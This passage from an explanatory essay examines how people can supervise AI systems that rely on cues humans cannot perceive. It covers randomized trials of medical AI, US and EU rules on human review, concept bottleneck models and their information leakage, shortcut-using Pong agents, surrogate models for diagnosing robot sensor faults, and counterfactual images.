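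The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether such a model exists for the task. One often does when the data are a table of meaningful quantities, but this is less clear for images and electrical signals. Rudin points to image networks that justify a decision by matching parts of a picture to typical examples, but a doctor can check a match only by seeing what the two parts have in common.

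London's comparison with drugs also has a weakness, because a tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, while a network's inputs change with the scanner and how staff use it. The pneumonia detectors that recognized hospitals are one example of the problems this can cause. Drugs also work differently in different patients, but a trial of software still supports a narrower claim than a trial of a drug.

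A trial also measures average results, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. Knowable Magazine quotes the radiologist Charles Kahn on the difficulty of judging a finding that only the software can detect. Another radiologist, Nina Kottler, suggests supervising the pattern of radiologists' decisions. If a radiologist accepts 99 of every 100 results from a system that is only 95% accurate, someone should talk to that radiologist. Supervisors can do this without perceiving the system's cues, but someone has to keep establishing the right answers for its cases to know that it is still 95% accurate.

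### Detecting weak heart pumping from an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, but it does not measure how well the heart pumps. For that, doctors use an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that gives the ejection fraction. This is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out. The trials below treat a value of about 50% or less as low. Doctors have had limited success recognizing a low ejection fraction from an ECG, but neural networks can detect it from subtle patterns in the trace (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*).

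The first randomized trial, completed in the United States in 2021, involved 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* reports that doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients when their team received the network's results and in 1.6% when it did not. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, doctors received an email that told them the screening result was positive and suggested an echocardiogram, and a report that briefly described the algorithm and gave a phone number for questions. Doctors who neither ordered the scan nor explained their decision received further emails. Some of the benefit may have come from these reminders, although reminders about the wrong patients would have led to few extra diagnoses.

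*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial with 13,631 patients at a Taiwanese hospital, none of them under a cardiologist's care. The researchers used medical record numbers to divide patients at random into two groups. A network analyzed every patient's ECG, but doctors saw an on-screen alert only for high-risk patients in the intervention group. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose doctors knew about the flag with those whose doctors did not.

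| Within 30 days | Doctors saw alerts | Doctors did not |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction, all patients | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction, flagged patients | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| Low ejection fraction among flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 34.2% (79 of 231) | 20.2% (50 of 248) |
| Death from any cause, all patients | 4.3% | 4.5% |

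Doctors who saw the alerts scanned slightly fewer flagged patients but made more diagnoses, because they chose better which patients to scan. This is a little puzzling, since the alert was the same for every flagged patient and so did not indicate which of them to scan. Cardiologists may have helped, as they saw 29.3% of flagged patients in the intervention group and 23.5% in the control group, but the researchers decided to examine consultations only after seeing the data.

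The similar death rates are weak evidence of whether the alerts saved lives. The alerts led to roughly 30 extra diagnoses, while about 300 patients died in each group. Even if earlier treatment had helped every newly diagnosed patient, it would hardly have changed the number of deaths within 30 days.

Ahmed and colleagues combined these two trials with one of 1,195 pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Screening raised the rate of new diagnoses by 36% (95% confidence interval 12% to 64%), or one extra case for every 204 people screened. Doctors did not order significantly more echocardiograms in the two trials where they had a choice. Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on diagnoses as high in the text of their paper but low in its table. The lower rating is easier to defend because doctors knew which patients had AI results, and every woman in the Nigerian intervention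 group had an echocardiogram at the start, which would have found cases even if the AI had been useless. None of the trials shows whether patients lived longer or stayed out of hospital.

Doctors can supervise these networks without reading the cue because an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, gives them an independent answer. A false alarm usually leads to this scan, which is safe and shows that the alarm was false. The network does not prompt a scan for patients it fails to flag. In earlier tests, the Taiwanese network caught 72.4% of cases, so a doctor who was reassured by the lack of an alert could miss more than a quarter. The trial gave no sign that doctors did this, since the rate of new diagnoses among unflagged patients was 1.21 times that in the trial's other group. But the confidence interval runs from 0.67 to 2.16, so the trial does not rule out a one-third fall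 in diagnoses among these patients.

### Selecting women for MRI from normal mammograms

MRI finds more breast cancers than mammography but costs too much to offer to everyone. In the Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial, a network called AISmartDensity selected women for MRI after radiologists had judged their mammograms normal. The network combines three estimates: a woman's underlying risk, how likely her breast tissue is to hide a tumor, and whether the image contains suspicious signs.

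The network flagged 4,555 of 59,810 women, and 1,315 of them joined the trial (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). The researchers randomly offered MRI to about half, while the others continued with ordinary screening. The main endpoint was late detection, defined as a cancer that appeared between screenings, an invasive tumor larger than 15 mm, or cancer in the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, the rate of late detection was 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 per 1,000 in the other, according to the final results, which the researchers published on November 30, 2026 (Hall, 2026, *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*).

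Each group had about 650 women, so these rates correspond to roughly 3 and 17 women. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time, but the numbers are too small to establish that the true reduction is fivefold.

The endpoint, "late detection", is also not the same as "advanced cancer". *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported on the 559 women who had the scan. MRI found cancer in 36 of them. Three of these cancers had reached the lymph nodes, and about a quarter of the tumors measured 17 mm or more. The final count of about three late detections therefore appears to leave out at least some cancers that the extra MRI found. There is a case for leaving them out, because these women learned of their cancer sooner than they otherwise would have.

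The Swedish trial also allows a rough comparison between a cue that radiologists can read and one they cannot. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, and an earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans in DENSE and 64.4 in the Swedish trial, and each method selected no more than about a tenth of women. Salim and colleagues conclude that traditional density measures capture much less of the relevant information. The trials differed in country and age group, so the true difference could be smaller. Density is only one readable cue, and Rudin could reasonably ask how well a points score would do if it combined density with age, family history and visible signs.

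The researchers randomized the MRI, not the AI. All the women in the trial had high scores, so the fall in late detection shows that MRI helps such women. The evidence that the network chose the right women comes from outside the randomized comparison. Among women with low scores, the rate of late detection was just under 3 per 1,000, so extra MRI could have prevented at most 3 late detections per 1,000 in that group. It prevented about 21 per 1,000 among the women the network flagged.

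Of the 559 women who had an MRI, 95 needed further examination and 71 had a biopsy, which found no cancer in 35 of them. Only a third of the women invited agreed to take part, and those who declined might have had different results. The trial took place at one hospital, and some of the researchers had developed the network. The network remains a research tool and is not approved for clinical use. Longer follow-up is needed to show whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

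Finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients. AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a separate study in which MRI found more early cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced ones. A US trial of another network, Mirai, will therefore provide limited evidence of benefit. According to UCSF's *Mirai-MRI*, every participant is a high-risk woman who gets an MRI, and the primary objective is to estimate how many cancers the scans detect. Without a comparison group, the researchers cannot tell how many of those cancers ordinary screening would have found in time.

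### What randomization adds

Most claims about imperceptible cues in medicine are based on old records. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) announced Percival, a model trained on about 400,000 CT scans from about 50,000 patients, in October 2026. Percival can find traces of conditions that were not the reason for the scan, such as chronic kidney disease and an irregular heartbeat, and it flagged pancreatic cancer much more reliably than a similar model. Its developers are still testing it outside the clinic and hope to start trying it out in early 2027.

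A model's accuracy on old scans shows that the scans contain useful information, but not that doctors would learn anything new from the model. A model could, for example, recognize kidney disease from a dialysis catheter, as some models recognized a collapsed lung from a chest drain. In a randomized trial, alerts from such a model would produce no extra diagnoses. A trial can therefore expose this kind of shortcut even if nobody has thought of it, as Pfungst's tests did with Hans.

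Old records can also make early detection look more useful than it is. Suppose a tumor will kill a patient in 2030 whatever doctors do. If doctors find it in 2028, the patient survives two years after diagnosis, and if a model finds it in 2026, the patient survives four. In a study of survival after diagnosis, the model would appear to add two years of life, but a randomized trial that counted deaths in both groups would show no benefit.

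The TRICORDER trial in the UK shows how much the results of randomized and other comparisons can differ. It tested an AI stethoscope that detects heart failure, irregular rhythms and valve disease. According to Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, the researchers randomly assigned 96 primary care practices to receive the stethoscopes and training, and 109 to continue as usual, which together served about 1.55 million people. The two main endpoints, set out in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, were how often doctors diagnosed heart failure and how many of those diagnoses followed a hospital admission instead of a visit to a community clinic.

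The stethoscope's manufacturer, Eko Health, reported in *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) that detection of heart failure was 2.3 times higher among patients examined with the device. But the comparison between randomized groups gave a ratio of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), and the share of diagnoses made in hospital did not differ significantly either. The statistics blog StatsChat (2026) concludes that there is no good evidence of a benefit.

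One reason for the discrepancy is that doctors decided whom to examine. Suppose a practice has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are breathless. Over a year, its doctors diagnose heart failure in 10 of the breathless patients and 9 of the others. If they use the stethoscope only on breathless patients, the diagnosis rate will be 10% among those they examine and 1% among the rest, even if the AI is switched off. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing patients with similar records, but records rarely contain everything that made a doctor suspicious.

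Another reason is that doctors seldom used the device. They recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than 2 for every 100. Even if the stethoscope had multiplied detection by 2.3 in the patients examined, and they had otherwise been at average risk, the overall rate would have risen by only about 2%. The result therefore does not show that the AI fails when doctors use it, and Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* says that the technology worked well. The trial does show that supplying the stethoscopes and training did not noticeably increase diagnoses within a year, which matters more to a health service deciding whether to buy them.

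### US and EU rules on human review

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
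- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that person recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

A program that suggests a drug dose from a patient's age and kidney function, and displays the guideline it applied, could qualify. A neural network that suggested the same dose without showing a basis for it would fail the fourth condition. A network that analyzes ECGs or mammograms fails the first condition, even if it displays a full explanation of its output.

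The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance cannot waive the first condition for software that analyzes images or signals, because Congress wrote that condition into the law.

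A product that fails the conditions can still reach the market, but the FDA reviews it as a device, so the law in effect accepts evidence of performance in place of a basis the doctor can read. This is close to London's position, but the evidence is often weaker than a randomized trial. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which usually doesn't require a randomized trial. Knowable Magazine reports that the FDA had cleared about 1,400 AI devices by early 2026, roughly three quarters of them for radiology.

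The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Under Article 14, developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

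Article 14 does not require overseers to be able to perceive every cue. A radiologist who knew how often a network was wrong, and for which patients, might understand its limitations well enough without knowing what it had detected in a particular scan. But a radiologist with no grounds for disagreeing with the network can make little use of the power to override it.

This duty does not yet apply to medical devices. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and during 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments both backed a new date of August 2, 2028. Until then, manufacturers must still provide clinical evidence under the EU's existing rules for medical devices.

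### Where outcome testing fails

Trials need very large numbers of participants to detect differences in rare outcomes. A trial reported by HealthDay (2026) compared AI-supported mammogram reading with standard double reading in 105,934 women. The rate of cancers appearing between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was large enough to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, but researchers would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference as small as the one observed.

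Slow outcomes create a different problem, because software changes faster than patients' health. ScreenTrustMRI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result more than five and a half years later. If the developers retrain the network in the meantime, the trial will not have tested the new version, which may rely on different cues. With a readable model, they could at least compare the old rules with the new ones.

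A trial's results may also not apply to other equipment or patients. Ahmed and colleagues warn that ECG networks' performance can vary with the recording device and patient group. Two of the three trials they combined used networks that originated at the Mayo Clinic, so the results may not hold for other developers' networks.

Hospitals can monitor for some of these changes. If a new mammography machine made every image slightly brighter, a network that had flagged 8% of women might start to flag 15%, and staff would notice within weeks. But if the network still flagged 8% and chose the wrong women, the hospital might learn of the problem only when cancers appeared in women it had not flagged, which could take two years or more.

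Finally, trials can miss harms that researchers do not measure. In Taiwan, the alerts changed which patients had echocardiograms without increasing the total number. An echocardiogram also reveals other problems, such as faulty heart valves. If a patient with a bad valve missed a scan because a flagged patient had one instead, none of the trial's main measurements would have recorded the loss.

Average results can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose the Taiwanese network worked badly for a group that made up 5% of flagged patients. The trial would have included about 30 of them in each arm, with perhaps three or four new diagnoses, far too few to tell whether the alerts helped or harmed the group.

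## Tests of translating cues into terms people can read

Rudin's readable models work best on tables of meaningful quantities. Researchers have tried to extend the approach to pixels and raw sensor readings by first using software to convert them into such quantities.

A concept bottleneck model bases every decision on a layer of named, human-readable quantities. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), an encoder g turns the input x into concepts, ĉ = g(x), and a second function f turns the concepts into the answer, ŷ = f(ĉ). A network for chest X-rays might estimate the width of the heart and the amount of fluid around the lungs, then diagnose heart failure from those two numbers alone. A radiologist could check both numbers against the image, correct one, and see whether the diagnosis changed. The design conveys only what people have already named,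 so it offers less than a system that truthfully reports its latent knowledge.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents of this kind for nine Atari games. The agents choose each move in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
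2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A decision tree compares these numbers with thresholds and picks a move.

The researchers trained a small neural network to play using the concepts, then fitted the tree to imitate it. The tree itself plays the game, so anyone who reads it can see how the agent decides. In a skiing game, for example, the agent turned right because it was more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag. These agents did at least as well as conventional deep networks on all nine games.

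In Pong, the tree that Delfosse and colleagues obtained moved the agent's paddle according to its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle, and largely ignored the ball. The saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues had instead suggested that their winning Pong agent attended mostly to its own paddle.

This works because the game's programmers made the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a 99.6% correlation between them. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide to where the ball was. A supervisor could watch any number of ordinary games without learning whether the agent was following the ball or the paddle.

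The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Agents that had easily beaten it now scored no better than agents that moved at random. Conventional deep networks failed too, although their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player.

The evidence is stronger for the readable agents than for the deep networks. The opponent's paddle appears in the tree, and hiding the paddle confirms that the agent needed it. A deep network might fail without an opponent because it has never seen such a screen. Delfosse and colleagues also tested a version of Pong in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and they cite both versions as reasons to doubt the maps. The maps could still be accurate, since a network can respond to all three objects and be unable to play without one of them, but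 a supervisor can't learn of that dependence from a map that marks all three.

The two teams trained different agents, so the later result does not prove that Greydanus and colleagues misread theirs. But neither team's maps singled out the opponent's paddle, whereas saliency maps had revealed the hint pixels.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. It could then play whether or not the opponent was visible. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, up from 17.2 before the change and above a human player's 14.6, so it did not need the shortcut to score well. Rewarding the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball also stopped it from relying on the opponent. The retrained agent could have found another shortcut, as the knee X-ray networks did, but a supervisor could check for one by reading the new tree.

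The conditions were very favorable because the object extractor was nearly perfect, reading positions from the game's memory instead of working them out from the picture. The researchers also tested agents with 5% of objects hidden and random errors of about 3 pixels added to the positions. These agents still learned comparable policies in every game but one. However, they used a neural network in place of the readable tree, so the test does not show how well the tree would perform with such errors.

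Someone also has to choose the right vocabulary. When the researchers removed relations such as distance, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, while neural networks did clearly worse in only one because they could compute the relations from their other inputs. The vocabulary also had no terms for describing a maze, which matters in Ms. Pac-Man. Developers can readily name a paddle and give its position, but for the retinal pattern that reveals a patient's sex, they would first have to discover which terms to include.

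### Hidden information in named concepts

A bottleneck helps a supervisor only if each concept's name accurately describes what it represents. Critics object that a concept can also carry information its name doesn't describe, which they call leakage.

Suppose the first part of a network estimates the probability that an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, and the second part uses that number to diagnose pneumonia. The network was trained on X-rays from two hospitals, and pneumonia is much more common at hospital A. When fluid is plainly visible, the first part might output 0.93 for patients from A and 0.91 for patients from B. A radiologist would correctly read both as "fluid present". But the second part can learn that 0.93 means hospital A and raise the probability of pneumonia accordingly, so the network bases its diagnosis partly on the hospital despite the bottleneck.

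*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as follows, where I measures the information that one quantity carries about another:

I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

In the example, the true concept is the same for both patients, so only the predicted concept can help tell them apart. The paper also describes leakage between concepts, as when the number for fluid contains information about the width of the heart.

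Checking whether the concepts are accurate will not reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, and that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect performance. Rounding each concept to yes or no, as models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do, would erase the difference between 0.93 and 0.91. But some leakage remains even with yes-or-no concepts, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), which treats leakage as a form of shortcut learning. For instance, a network with 50 such concepts could mark a rare and irrelevant one "yes" for most patients from hospital A.

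One test for leakage is to predict the answer using only concepts that should be irrelevant to it, and see whether accuracy stays above chance. Another is to replace the predicted concepts with their true values. This should not reduce accuracy if the model uses what the concepts mean, but in the X-ray example it would remove the clue to the hospital. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used the replacement test and a third test that shuffles the concepts. One existing design leaked strongly because its final layer used information about the answer contained in the exact strength of each concept. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

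A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs on leakage, measured as how much more information about the answer the predicted concepts carried than the true ones. The standard design scored 0.052, and two others scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer directly from the image instead of from its concepts, so a supervisor who read those concepts would not have seen what the decision was based on. The comparison used only one training run per design, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

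*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that some designs let extra information bypass an incomplete list of concepts, and that closing the bypass can make the model substantially less accurate. The extra information might be a valid cue that nobody has named or a shortcut, and developers cannot tell which from the accuracy figure. For supervision, an openly labeled bypass seems preferable to a hidden leak, because developers can switch it off and measure how many decisions change.

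Leakage was probably not a problem in Pong, because the positions came from the game's memory and training the agent could not change how the extractor encoded them. When a system learns its concepts and decisions together, training can change how the concepts are encoded, so leakage is possible.

### A readable imitation of a walking robot

Developers have to build in a bottleneck before training, but they can fit a surrogate to a finished policy. A surrogate is a simpler, readable model that imitates the policy. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a neural network that controls a simulated four-legged robot called Go2. The network receives 57 inputs, including joint positions, rotation and foot contacts, and sets targets for 12 joints. A small, constant error of 0.3 radians per second in the gyroscope's measurement of turning prevented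 the robot from walking properly in all 16 trials. Someone watching would see that the robot had failed but not why.

The surrogate exploits the fact that walking is repetitive. For each joint, it predicts

target = normal gait + correction

where the normal gait depends only on the commanded speed and the point in the stride. The correction is a baseline plus a separate contribution from each input, and the surrogate limits it to 0.15 in either direction. Because the contributions simply add up, an engineer can see how much each sensor accounts for.

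To find a faulty sensor, Ziegler and colleagues first recorded the robot walking without faults. They divided the stride into 20 parts and calculated the average and standard deviation of each correction in each part. During a suspect walk, their method flags any correction more than two standard deviations from its average for that part. It then credits each sensor that pushed a flagged correction in the abnormal direction.

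For example, suppose the correction to a knee normally averages 0.02 at some point in the stride, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The method would flag a correction of 0.07. If the gyroscope's contribution had risen from its normal 0.01 to 0.05, its score would go up by 0.04. If a foot sensor's had fallen from 0.01 to 0, its score would go down by 0.01. The method adds these scores over the whole walk and reports the sensor with the highest total.

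Once the faulty sensor is identified, the software replaces its reading with the healthy average for that point in the stride or, if the reading normally varies little, estimates the error and subtracts it. The original policy still makes every decision. In one case, the sensor on a rear thigh joint was off by 0.3. The surrogate attributed 49% of the abnormal correction to that sensor, and correcting its reading raised the number of successful walks from 3 of 16 to 16 of 16.

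The researchers tested diagnosis on 37 faults, such as stuck readings, gradual drift and false foot contacts. They tested repair on 20 of these faults in 640 new 20-second trials. A walk counted as successful if the robot stayed up and kept close to the commanded speed and direction. They compared their surrogate with one built from boosted trees, a common method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

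| Source of the diagnosis | Faults correctly named | Successful walks |
|---|---|---|
| None (no repair) | – | 259 of 640 |
| Boosted-tree surrogate | 5 of 37 | 277 of 640 |
| Gait surrogate | 27 of 37 | 429 of 640 |
| Policy's own gradients | 33 of 37 | 408 of 640 |
| Researchers supply the right answer | 37 of 37 | 451 of 640 |

The gait surrogate achieved 170 of the 192 extra successes possible with a perfect diagnosis. Gradients measure how sensitive the policy's output is to each input, so computing them requires access to the policy's internals, which a customer may not have.

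Accurate imitation is poor evidence that an explanation is useful. The two surrogates imitated the policy equally well, each explaining about 98% of the variation in its actions during fault-free walking. Someone choosing between them by that figure could have picked the one that named 5 faults, whose repairs were not a statistically significant improvement over doing nothing.

This is probably because many sensor readings rise and fall together in normal walking, so a surrogate can credit a correction to the wrong sensor and still predict the right action. Similarly, in ordinary games of Pong, a surrogate that followed the ball would almost perfectly imitate an agent that follows the opponent's paddle, because the heights of the ball and the paddle are 99.6% correlated. Separating the two explanations requires a hidden opponent or a broken sensor. Ziegler and colleagues are more cautious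 about the cause, because the two methods flagged different moments in each walk and the tests reused the same faults.

The overall improvement also depends heavily on the choice of faults. While developing the method, the researchers selected ten of the faults partly because the method did well on them. The repair tests included nine of these. The share of successful walks rose from 32% to 76% on those nine faults and from 47% to 60% on the other eleven. The smaller gain is probably a better guide to how the method would do on faults the researchers had not seen in advance.

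In a more realistic test, the software had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault during the same walk. Successes rose from 259 to 382. The software raised no alarms in 64 fault-free walks, though with so few walks the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 6%. The faults were present from the start, and the software could not intervene for more than the first five seconds, so it could not help robots that fell quickly.

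These tests all ran in simulation with a single policy, and the records of healthy walking used foot contacts supplied by the simulator. On two other simulated robots, the method named only 6 of 13 faults on one and 8 of 13 on the other. It still raised successful walks from 197 to 305 of 352 on the first and from 162 to 265 on the second, but gradients did better on both, the reverse of the result on Go2. A boosted-tree surrogate with a different design also improved walking on these robots, so the failure on Go2 doesn't show that boosted trees are always useless for this purpose.

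The method finds broken sensors rather than shortcuts the policy has learned, because it defines normal as whatever the policy does when its sensors are working. If the policy had learned to rely on a vibration peculiar to the laboratory floor, that reliance would be part of the record of normal behavior, and the software would never flag it.

### Images altered to change a model's answer

A saliency map shows where in an image a network responds, but not which feature it responds to. A counterfactual image, which is a copy altered until the network's output changes, can help identify that feature. If a network classifies a mole as melanoma but an altered copy as harmless, and the two images differ only in the amount of hair on the skin, a dermatologist can name hair as the cue. Stanford HAI reports that dermatologists and computer scientists auditing skin classifiers found one that had wrongly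 associated hairiness with melanoma.

Changing the network's answer is easy, but changing it informatively is harder. The faint perturbations in the experiments on image networks reverse an answer without giving a doctor anything to see. Many researchers therefore use a second network that generates realistic images. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, from Google, describes a method with four steps:

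1. Train a classifier for the task.
2. Train a generator to recreate the classifier's images so closely that the classifier gives them the same answers.
3. Raise and lower each of the generator's internal settings, and keep the ones that most affect the classifier's answer.
4. Show experts the same image with one setting raised and lowered, and ask them what has changed and why it might matter.

Each change appears separately, so a striking one cannot distract from a subtle one, but a single change may shift the classifier's answer without reversing it. Software searches for the cue and people only have to recognize it, whereas Pfungst had to guess which cue to alter in his tests.

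The researchers applied the method to eight tasks using photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina, and chest X-rays. The table gives some of the results.

| The classifier's prediction | Change that made it more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens | Known sign |
| Low hemoglobin | Fainter blood vessels on the eye | Known sign |
| Low hemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Confounding by sex and age |
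| High blood sugar | Less of a pale ring around the cornea | Effect of who remained in the screening program |
| High blood sugar | Paler edges of the eyelids | Possible new sign, related to oil glands |
| Male sex, from the retina | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Possibly nearsightedness or pigmentation in this dataset |

Low hemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner. Doctors can see eyeliner in a photograph, but few would think to ask whether a blood test prediction depended on it. The panel said developers would need to deal with this before anyone used such a model. Photographing the same people with and without eyeliner would directly test whether the prediction depends on it.

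To explain the result for the pale ring, the panel needed to know how the data were collected, because examining the eye alone would not have suggested the reason. Both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age, so one would expect them to go together. But the photographs came from a program that screened people with diabetes for eye disease and referred the sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

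Exposure also affected the classifier that flagged abnormal chest X-rays, perhaps because exposure varies more in bedside X-rays of sicker patients. The paper is inconsistent about the direction. It attributes the effect to overexposure in one passage and to underexposure in others.

For some changes, the panel's experts could see the difference in the animated images but could neither describe it clearly nor explain it. The study had only one ophthalmologist for the eye images and one radiologist for the X-rays, so other specialists might have read some changes differently. The researchers stress that their method generates hypotheses and does not establish causes. It also works best on standardized images and would work poorly on skin photographs taken from varying distances and angles.

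Realism can also conflict with accuracy about the classifier. Ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish the retinal images in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* from real ones, which makes the images easier to interpret. But *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most informative image for an audit is one that is close to the original and that the classifier accepts as the other class, which is not necessarily the most realistic image. A generator that produces only natural-looking changes may leave out a nonrobust feature that the classifier uses. The 2026 paper therefore uses no generator. It identifies the parts of images that lead the classifier to a positive answer and transfers them to other images.

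### Teaching people a machine's cue

Once someone has named a cue, other people may be able to learn to see it. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) tried this with the sex differences that ophthalmologists cannot see in retinal photographs.

Researchers trained a network to recognize sex from photographs of the retina, then studied saliency maps and photographs that software had altered so the network would classify them as more male or more female. The more male versions had extra vessel-like lines and a sharper optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers used these pictures to form hypotheses rather than treating them as explanations. They tested 14 hypotheses about measurable differences between men's and women's eyes on photographs that were new to the network. Nine held up in a first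 set of 100 photographs, and five of those held up in a second set of 400. In men, the retinal vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images then looked at 100 pairs of photographs and chose the man's eye in each. Both groups repeated the task after about 15 minutes of training, in which they saw a short presentation on the differences and practiced on 50 pairs with feedback.

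| Correct choices | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 66.2% |

A cue that specialists could not perceive thus became partly perceptible within 15 minutes, and their years of examining retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with earlier research on sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill thought to require long experience. Once researchers had identified and explained a simple distinguishing feature, beginners did as well as professionals. Finding a cue may be harder than learning to use it.

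It is less clear whether people were using the five differences. Each is small, and the largest would identify the man's eye in only about 58% of pairs if the measurements followed a normal distribution. Someone who combined all five perfectly would reach about 65% if the differences were independent, but they aren't, because longer vessels tend to have more branches. The participants did slightly better than that. They may have learned something else from the practice pairs, or judged the vessels better than the measuring software did.

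*Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* (Hegdé, 2020) reports an experiment in which people without medical training learned to detect certain patterns of cancer in mammograms using only the images and feedback on their answers. If the ophthalmologists learned in the same way, they could recognize a man's retina without being able to say how, and would be little better at explaining the network's decisions. Including a group that received the practice pairs without the presentation would help to test whether they did.

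Delavari and colleagues confirmed that men's and women's retinas differ in these five ways, but did not test whether their network's answers depended on those differences. The Google study found a different cue, the visibility of vessels in the layer beneath the retina.

AUC measures how often a classifier would pick the man's eye from a pair, so the trained ophthalmologists' score is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.66. That is close to the score of the network they learned from, which was trained on 3,306 images and scored 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. The best earlier network, trained on about 1.8 million images, scored 0.97. If that network and a trained ophthalmologist judged the same pairs and erred independently, the network would be right about 94% of the time when they disagreed.

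## Tests of restricting what an agent may sense or use

Naming a cue does not stop an agent from using it, and people cannot name every cue. Developers can instead restrict what the agent senses or uses. They can remove a sensor channel, such as a robot's joint positions, mask part of an input, such as the background of a camera image, or train the model to ignore some feature of the full input.

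In the Pong example described earlier, the developers deleted the opponent's paddle from the agent's list of objects. Adversarial training, also described earlier, instead teaches image networks to ignore nonrobust features, which somewhat reduces their ordinary accuracy. The difference matters to a supervisor because a policy cannot respond directly to an input it never receives, whereas a model trained to ignore a feature might still use it.

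### How an easy cue crowds out the intended one

A policy could improve by losing information because training works by correcting errors. Once the policy avoids errors by using an easy cue, it has few errors left from which to learn a harder one.

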